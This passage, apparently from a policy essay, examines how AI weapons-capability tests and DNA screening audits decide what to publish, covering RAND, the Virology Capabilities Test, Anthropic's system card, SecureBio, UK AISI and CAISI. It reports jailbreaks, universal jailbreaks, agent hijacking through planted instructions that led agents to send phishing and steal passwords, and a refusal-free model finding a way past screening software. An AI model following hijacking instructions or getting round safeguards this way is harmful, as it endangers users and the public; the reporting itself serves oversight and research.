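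The work began with a small trial in 2023. According to the MIT student newspaper The Tech (2025), Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington generated alternative versions of ricin on a computer and submitted the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed screening. When they presented the work at a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them against distributing the paper.

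The researchers brought makers of screening software and DNA suppliers into the project, and they helped write the repairs and became co-authors of the study. In the larger test, thousands of variants had got through screening. After the repairs, the software caught on average about 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to still work as toxins or other harmful proteins. The remaining 3% may overstate the danger, since IFP notes that a few harmless proteins rewritten in a similar way did not reliably keep their function when researchers made them.

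This audit also had a second round, which went better than the one at MIT. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four repaired tools on shorter fragments. Two detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The abstract does not identify which tools did better. The 2025 paper names the makers who took part, but its abstract does not rank their products either.

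The software makers repaired their tools even though their scores were anonymous. They sell software that detects dangerous sequences, and one repair can reach every supplier that uses it. They also got public credit for helping. Two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and IDT, present the study on their websites. A supplier that had behaved well in the MIT test could not have advertised it, because no outsider could have confirmed the claim.

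### Access to the withheld data

The *Science* paper leaves out data and code that would help someone repeat the evasion. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds this material and decides who may see it. Horvitz described the arrangement in a 2025 blog post, *When AI Meets Biology*. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign a usage agreement with confidentiality terms. The material can be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another custodian can take over if IBBIS can't continue.

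Tiered access lets a qualified sceptic check the study without giving everyone the same help. But critics need permission from the custodian, IBBIS, which has an interest in the subject. IBBIS maintains its own free screening tool, which Tessa Alexanian, the study's second author, spent several years building, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). A critic of such tools would have more reason to trust the process if the committee published how many requests it refused and why.

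The results of three other sets of test orders to DNA suppliers remain unpublished, partly to avoid exposing specific weaknesses, according to an IFP essay. Its authors helped with one set and reviewed evidence from the other two. They write that critics hotly debated the method of a public 2025 study, but that non-public studies support its general conclusion that screening is inadequate. Readers can't check those non-public studies. The authors work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds screening projects, so they are well informed but not neutral.

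### Whether the names should have stayed secret

The security argument for anonymity is that a malicious buyer would use a published list to find the weakest supplier. IFP calls the remedy "strategic ambiguity" and compares it to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police trace stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried it. Similarly, a would-be attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order.

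This argument was weak for the suppliers that the MIT team tested. Of the 38, 36 shipped, so a buyer choosing at random would have succeeded about 95% of the time, and a list of names could hardly have improved those odds. Not knowing which suppliers screen deters people only when a good share of suppliers would catch them. In IFP's own model, screening does little until more than about half of suppliers do it, and the target is 80%. At that level, a list of the remaining 20% would be very useful to an attacker. Anonymity therefore protects the public least when few suppliers screen, which is also when pressure on individual firms is most needed.

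LoJack also differs from screening in that car owners without the device harmed nobody else, so the police had no need to shame them into buying one. Ambiguity about which DNA suppliers screen protects those that do not and removes one reason for them to start.

The case against anonymity is that it neither rewards careful firms nor penalizes careless ones. The second round and the IGSC members' complaints about losing customers both fit this argument. But publishing only the 36 names would not have solved the problem, because the list would not have distinguished suppliers that spotted the sequences and shipped them lawfully from suppliers that never looked. It would also have included the supplier that asked about ricin. To reward care, the team would have had to publish what each supplier detected and how it responded, which is also the information an attacker would most want.

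It is also unclear how much customers would have cared. A company that buys face-analysis software wants it to be accurate, but a DNA supplier's screening questions benefit the public and only delay the biologist placing the order. The German supplier's customers began to care about screening when their grants depended on it.

The new US policy uses that incentive by naming firms. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the Department of Health and Human Services will keep a public list of suppliers that meet the requirements. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* already offered a list of suppliers that said they followed the 2024 framework. IFP had warned in June 2026 that public lists of this kind show attackers which suppliers to avoid. The day after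 the policy came out, Monrad and colleagues praised it as a big step towards their goals, which still included strategic ambiguity.

The two aims conflict, but researchers who may buy only from approved suppliers need to know which suppliers are approved. An attacker would learn less from this list than from a table of failures, since a supplier missing from the list may still screen orders. The list also gives suppliers a commercial reason to take part, because only those on it can sell to federally funded laboratories.

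## Weapons tests of AI models

The MIT team published its method but did not name the DNA suppliers. Early tests of whether AI models help with weapons also kept the products anonymous. Most testers now name the model and publish its score but keep the questions secret.

### RAND's two unnamed chatbots

In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published one of the first careful studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams of three played the attackers, and each wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. Twelve of the teams were in the main comparison. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet and a chatbot, with a different chatbot for each team. The three extra teams had unusual backgrounds, such as operational experience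 with little knowledge of biology or chatbots. Team members had seven weeks and could spend at most 80 hours each, according to the trade-press article *AI Ramps Up Threat of Low-Cost Biological Weapons*.

Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between those made with a chatbot and those made without one. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports RAND's conclusion that chatbots do not make a biological attack by terrorists or other private groups more likely. Walsh thought this conclusion might overstate the result, since the study covered only planning. The study was also small, with four teams using each chatbot and four using neither, so only a very large effect would have stood out from the ordinary differences between teams.

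RAND did not name the two chatbots it tested, so readers could not tell whether the result applied to the best models of the time, and nobody could repeat the test on the same products. It also meant that no company was publicly accountable for the result. Anonymity had little security value for the main result, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing the name of a chatbot that didn't help. It was more useful for protecting the details, since some teams used jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) and a name would have shown which product was vulnerable to them. The models of 2023 are far weaker than current ones, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

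### Named models and closed questions

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its questions ask for help with laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and often include a photograph of the result. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. In the recommended format, the model must pick all the correct statements from several given with each question. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

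The test's makers named the models and published their scores. The table combines SecureBio's results with later ones from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) reported two of the SecureBio results in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

| Model | Developer | Tester | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|
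| o1 | OpenAI | SecureBio | 35% |
| o3 | OpenAI | SecureBio | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | SecureBio | About 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 59% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026 and published scores from both the old and new versions. Mythos 5 beat Opus 5 on the new version, 59% to 55%, but lost on the old one, 56% to 59%.

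All six models scored far above the expert average, so exceeding it no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and covers laboratory work that legitimate virologists also do. This weakens the security argument for keeping the questions private, though troubleshooting advice can still help someone who intends harm. The stronger reason for keeping them private is to keep the answers out of later models' training data.

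Publishing these scores also puts a different kind of pressure on companies than Gender Shades did. A high virology score is partly a selling point, because drug developers want a model that understands their experiments, whereas a high error rate on darker-skinned women was plainly a fault. An AI company can respond to a worrying score by adding safeguards instead of making the model worse at biology, but the VCT score does not measure whether those safeguards work.

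### Whether novices can use the knowledge

A model may answer questions correctly and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a controlled trial of how much AI models help novices. The novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, including the VCT. Some had AI models and the internet, while the control group had only the internet. Both groups had an hour and a half for the multiple-choice tests and up to 13 hours for the longest virology task.

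Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests using only the internet, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not using the models' full abilities. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

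This is much stronger evidence of help than RAND found with older models, but RAND's teams had to write a whole plan, while the novices had to answer set questions with known answers. The trial was also "in silico", meaning on a computer. Nobody had to keep cells alive or notice a spoiled sample, so the trial cannot show how many novices would succeed in a laboratory.

The trial also shows how much a tester can publish safely. Its design, time limits and effect size are almost no help to an attacker, and they are far more informative than a statement that a model "provides uplift".

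### One system card, line by line

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic issued the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two are the same model. Fable has stricter safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos is for vetted users. (Anthropic released version 5.2 in November.)

The card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

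| Test | What Anthropic published | Mark set by Anthropic | Mark reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 | Yes |
| VCT | 0.58 | Expert average, 0.221 | Yes |
| Designing DNA orders that escape screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10, by at least one method | No |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | Charts of eight runs | 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Yes |
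| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Charts of eight runs per condition | Better than a public protein model | Yes |
| Attack planning with biology experts | Median rating of 2 out of 4 for help given | None | – |
| Attack planning with chemistry experts | Two ratings at specialist level, one of 0 | None | – |
| Planning a defence of crops, five biologists | Graders could not reliably tell generalists from specialists | None | – |
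| Weapon design by Anthropic's science fellows | Plans "marginally feasible" | None | – |

The first three tests bear on CB-1. Mythos 5.1 passed the mark on two of them, and Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. There is no published rule for drawing that conclusion from the three results. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities because it had already treated weaker models that way, and it applies the matching protections, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time. The safeguards are therefore better evidence of what Anthropic believes than the scores are.

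The verdict on CB-2 is harder to check. The model passed the thresholds on both automated tests that Anthropic considers relevant to new weapons, but Anthropic calls those tests necessary but not sufficient and decided that the model falls short of CB-2. It based the decision on human reviewers' observations that the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, gave unreliable estimates, and occasionally misread published research. In the exercise with five biologists, seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but specialists caught technical details it had missed.

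These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic publishes the scale the experts used. A 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, and no expert has yet given a model that rating. But Anthropic doesn't specify how many 4s would have changed its conclusion. It also understandably withholds the scenarios and conversations, so an outside biologist can't judge whether the reviewers were too harsh or too generous.

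Anthropic discloses one weakness in the exercise that outsiders could hardly have discovered. The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model, trained not to refuse, and Anthropic suspects this version had worse judgement than the final one. If so, the exercise understated what the released model can do. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped build tests, Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs, and Frontier Design Group ran the exercise with biologists. The card does not include an independent verdict on the biological risk from any of these outside organisations. Anthropic chose which results to combine and drew the conclusion.

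Anthropic has published worse news elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The information was embarrassing, and it would also have been useful to an attacker while the gap was open. Anthropic published the numbers after the gap had closed, when there was little security reason left to keep them secret.

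### What SecureBio could publish about OpenAI

An outside tester can publish its own account if its agreement with the developer allows it. OpenAI let SecureBio test GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing the model to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous biological questions. It also supplied a version of the model without learned refusals, so that refusals would not affect SecureBio's measurement of the model's knowledge.

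SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* names the model and its developer, OpenAI, and gives the scores. The model scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. It beat every human expert who had taken the knowledge tests, on all four of them. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

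The most sensitive result concerned DNA screening. The version without refusals reliably found a known way past one commercial screening program, though SecureBio judged it inconvenient for a criminal to use. The safeguarded version refused the task. SecureBio's public summary names the AI model but not the screening program, and it doesn't describe the method. This makes sense because naming the model lets readers know whose safeguards matter, while naming the program would point to a weakness in somebody else's defences.

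SecureBio also published an unfavourable result about the safeguards. After the limited release, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of high-risk biological prompts, and the model refused 66% of them, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio named the model, although such a comparison could guide an attacker to a weaker product. Restricted access to the model reduced the danger, and the summary contains none of the prompts the model did not refuse. The result also gave OpenAI a specific reason to improve the safeguards, which a virology score alone would not have done.

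SecureBio thanked OpenAI for the opportunity and hoped for more such work. A tester that depends on invitations has some reason to be tactful, even when it controls its methods. Still, the 66% figure is evidence that an invited tester can publish an unwelcome result.

### Nuclear weapons

US law removes much of a tester's choice about whether to disclose findings on nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data.

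Restricted Data is defined by its subject, regardless of its source. An official normally has to decide to classify a government document, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from library books. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret". Congress chose such a broad rule because a physicist could independently reach the same design as the government, and a rule that protected only government papers would not have covered that work.

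The government tested the rule in court in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. No higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with freedom of the press. It is even less settled how the rule applies to AI-generated text.

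A developer cannot grade its own model's answers on a weapons test because staff without security clearances are not allowed to see the correct ones. Even a cleared official could reveal a secret by telling them that an answer is wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, recognises this problem in general terms in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes outside assessors as particularly useful in classified areas where developers lack the data or expertise.

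Anthropic relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, to test its models for nuclear risks. The news site Axios reported in November 2024 that NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment since April. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA published the results. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that it does not run these tests itself, does not publish NNSA's findings, and receives only high-level metrics and guidance from the agency.

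In August 2025, Anthropic released one number, the accuracy of a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic built the classifier using a list of distinguishing signs from NNSA. In early tests on artificial conversations, it was right 96% of the time, missing about 5% of the weapons questions and raising no false alarms. That figure measures how well the filter works, not how much the model knows about building a bomb. The contents list of Anthropic's September 2026 card has no nuclear section.

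The public can confirm that the tests took place, which company and agency took part, and which early model they used. Anyone can also ask Claude harmless questions about reactors and see whether it refuses too often. Nobody without a clearance can check whether the model gives dangerous answers or whether NNSA's test was sound. Those who could check either work for the government or its laboratories, or sit on congressional committees with access to classified material.

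### A standard for what to report

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so developers decide how much to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. People from SecureBio and METR helped write it, and 23 outside experts, some from AI companies, commented on drafts. The standard covers tests made up of set questions or tasks, but not exercises with human attackers or trials with novices.

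STREAM has 28 criteria. They ask a developer to explain:

- which threat a test is about, and which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent;
- how many questions it has, who wrote the answers and how the grading works;
- which version of the model took it, with which safeguards, and what the testers did to get its best performance;
- how the model scored, how uncertain the score is and how people did on the same test;
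- how the results led to the overall conclusion, and what results would have led to a different one.

Each STREAM criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing, based only on information in the model's own report. Anthropic's 2026 card refers readers to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of several tests, and those descriptions would earn no credit under STREAM.

Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing points if they state in the report that they gave the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and if that party publicly vouches for them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest redacting sample questions. Their mock example blacks out the pathogen and every step of the procedure, but the reader can still see that the removed steps run to about a thousand words and that the question is roughly average in difficulty for the test.

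Reed and colleagues then scored three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed of the time, and some companies had published no report for their main model. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, and all three authors settled disagreements. The companies could comment before publication. All three reports predate STREAM, so their developers were not trying to meet it.

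| Report | Test it reported best | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | A set of laboratory biology tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT and a public weapons-knowledge test | 5 of 19 |

The reports did better taken together, since for 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, at least one developer had published at least part of what STREAM asks. The other developers presumably could have done the same. No report met any of the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the conclusion. More than a year later, the biology section of Anthropic's September 2026 card still has no sample question, and the card still gives no concrete description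 of the results that would have changed its CB-2 verdict.

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test. A developer could therefore get full marks for honestly describing a useless test, though readers could then see that it was useless.

### Whether secrecy hides weak tests

Critics of closed testing worry that secrecy meant to keep dangerous facts from attackers also hides bad tests from scientists. McCaslin and colleagues point to older industries where companies controlled the safety evidence. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

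The weapons tests show no sign of anything like that, but they have had ordinary weaknesses. For its report on o3, OpenAI used an easier form of the VCT in which the model only had to choose a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model looked no more capable. When SecureBio ran the harder form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier test had probably reached its ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but SecureBio's recommended method came out only afterwards, and only someone who had the questions could run the comparison.

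The automatic grader for Anthropic's DNA screening task may pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that would. Anthropic disclosed this and plans to retire the test. The Claude Opus 4 report also included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues could not tell from the description whether it required simple recall or planning.

Readers can detect many of these faults from the number of questions, the answer format, the grading method and the human scores, none of which would help an attacker. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, and security concerns cannot explain why it left out expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added these scores from published research, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts had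 taken the harder version of the VCT.

An outsider who has read only a description of a test can't tell whether the answer key is right, or whether the questions cover the steps where a real attacker would get stuck. STREAM relies on a third party who has seen the material to check these things. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that reviewing a test's design will not catch mistakes made in running it. Rerunning the test can catch them, but that takes time, money and a nearly identical copy of the model, and few organisations can do it.

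The reader then has to trust the third party, especially if no one else can check its work. Several companies use the VCT, so one of them may notice an error that SecureBio missed. For the nuclear tests, the agency that knows the answers also judges the results, and US law makes it hard for anyone outside the government to check its judgment.

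## Government testers that hide some developers' names and publish others

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests frontier models and names some developers while keeping others anonymous. The British body opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The American body, which is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute (NIST), took the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

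### Britain's code names

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) gave results for five language models from major labs under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. On more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, the models did about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several solved simple hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two could finish short software tasks by themselves but could not plan and carry out longer ones. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers even when nobody tried to get round their safeguards.

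AISI noted that "models are anonymised" when it introduced the code names, but did not explain why. Security would have been a weak reason, because every model failed the jailbreak tests and a list of names would have saved an attacker little effort. The same is true of a list of the DNA suppliers that shipped. Only the finding that some models gave harmful answers without a jailbreak could have led anyone to a particular product, and AISI could have left the names out of that finding alone.

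The need for access is a more likely reason. That same month the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that AISI could access models only if the companies agreed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The five models had already been released, but AISI would need the companies' goodwill to test the next ones before release. Whatever the reason, no company had to answer for its model's result, as with RAND's two unnamed chatbots.

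UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year and listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that took part. In late 2024 it also began naming developers alongside test results, when it and the US institute published joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) went back to pooling results, combining two years of tests to show how the whole field was changing. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the findings on safeguards without naming a company. AISI's testers got past the protections of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Protection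 still varied across companies.

Naming the companies with weaker safeguards could have led attackers to them, so AISI had a better security reason for anonymity here than in 2024. But anonymity also shields a company whose safeguards can be broken in minutes from comparison with one whose safeguards take hours to break.

In 2026 UK AISI published more results that named the models. That spring it evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and described the model as one of the strongest it had tested, and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. In July it reported on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models with downloadable weights, which it had picked as candidates for the most capable at hacking among such models.

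### The American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI never gave Chinese companies code names. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (30 September 2025) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. One US model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert a model from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model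 were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a contest between American AI and "adversary AI", and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

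CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but less capable than the leading American models.

CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, shows that a government tester can add to a developer's own figures. DeepSeek reported that V4 was about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. V4 did well on the tests DeepSeek had reported and worse on others, including a private CAISI test of moving software between programming languages, where it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

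CAISI combined its benchmarks with a method from school testing, which treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and sets the chance of success at

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were therefore more than ten times DeepSeek's.

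Although this was a government's test of a rival country's product, CAISI took some care to be fair. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

On 23 July 2026 the two governments' testers jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It covers two tests. In one, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In the other, it attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

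| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | "Most cyber-capable" US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser test | 32% | 24% | Not given in the text |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The GLM-5.2 figure in the second row comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The text of the joint report names the Chinese models but gives only averages for the American ones. The testers also mention four closed models, unnamed there, that had completed the network attack, one of them in six of ten attempts and another in seven. They report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure full ability, so readers cannot tell how well those safeguards would have worked.

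### What CAISI publishes about American developers

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models include American models mainly for comparison. Much less is public about the tests that US developers agree to. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section on CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

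The order cannot have been absolute, since the Kimi K3 report came out in July, though that report covered a Chinese model and had a British co-author. The public heard about the government's work on American models in other ways. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had worked closely with OpenAI before the debut of GPT-5.6, and that Google itself had announced that it gave the government early access to a model.

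Members of both parties objected. In a 26 June letter, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department why it had blocked the reports. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

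The table sets out how the two bodies have treated developers' names.

| Date | Tester | Models | Treatment of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AISI | Five released models | Withheld, with separate results under code names |
| Late 2024 | AISI and the US institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | Published |
| September 2025 | CAISI | Three from DeepSeek, four American | Published, with US security results pooled in the summary |
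| December 2025 | AISI | Two years of tests | Pooled, with no companies named in the government's account of safeguards |
| Spring 2026 | AISI | GPT-5.5 | Published |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, three American | Published, with each model's scores |
| From June 2026 | CAISI | Other assessments | Reports reportedly blocked |
| July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, leading US models | Chinese names published, US results pooled in the text |

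### Why the treatment differs

Open weights partly explain why government testers name some developers and not others. Anyone can test an open-weight model without its maker's permission, which makes a test easier to arrange. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud computers, and AISI planned further tests of Kimi K3 for when Moonshot released the weights. But customers can also buy access to closed American models, and CAISI published scores for several of them by name, so open weights don't determine whether testers name a developer.

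The testers' need for developers' goodwill explains more of the pattern. The Kimi K3 report pooled its results for American models, which almost certainly depended on the developers' help because ordinary customers cannot switch off the safeguards on a closed model. AISI's use of code names in 2024 also fits this explanation. The evidence is circumstantial, however, because no published agreement shows a company asking for anonymity, and AISI's GPT-5.5 evaluation shows that a tester can name a company whose cooperation it needs.

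The best-documented explanation is rivalry between governments. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to assess both American and foreign systems, but the instruction to publish evaluations concerned Chinese models. Lutnick's remarks also strongly support this explanation. But rivalry alone doesn't explain why the government would stop publishing results on Chinese propaganda, as Khanna says it did.

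The danger to the public doesn't explain the pattern either. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so when CAISI published the 94% figure, it told attackers about a weakness that will remain. CAISI could reasonably have decided that warning buyers was worth that risk. But that is also a reason to name American companies whose safeguards fail, since they can fix a closed model before the findings are published.

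### The unpublished White House framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else. It also provided for "trusted partners", who would get a model before the public.

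Officials finished the framework by the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House then decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People who attended the briefings described parts of it to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and excludes open models. The government must keep submitted models in secure environments and log who uses them.

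*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in early September to publish the framework. A week earlier, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy asks for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the rules for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmarks. It argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of the programme cannot find out why.

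On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records requested on its framework for reviewing AI before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the refusal letter and its index of the 60 withheld pages. The government withheld the seven-page framework on grounds that include national security and the confidentiality of internal deliberations. For another 28 records, which identify trusted partners, it also cited commercial confidentiality because the names came from companies' customer lists.

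The commercial argument for withholding a customer list is plausible, but the security argument for withholding the framework is harder to assess. The national security exemption covers only classified information, yet in August a White House official reportedly described the framework as unclassified while declining to "broadcast" it. Officials may have classified it since, or they may be relying on a claim that a court would reject. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the question. In any case, describing how to log access to a model, or who decides whether the model needs a review, would help an attacker much less than publishing the test tasks would.

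Publishing the framework would let outsiders see what the government had promised to examine and what it had promised to keep secret, without revealing how any model had performed. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the AI Now Institute, complains in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that with both the framework and the evaluations secret, the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are relevant or good.

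### Who the American testers answer to

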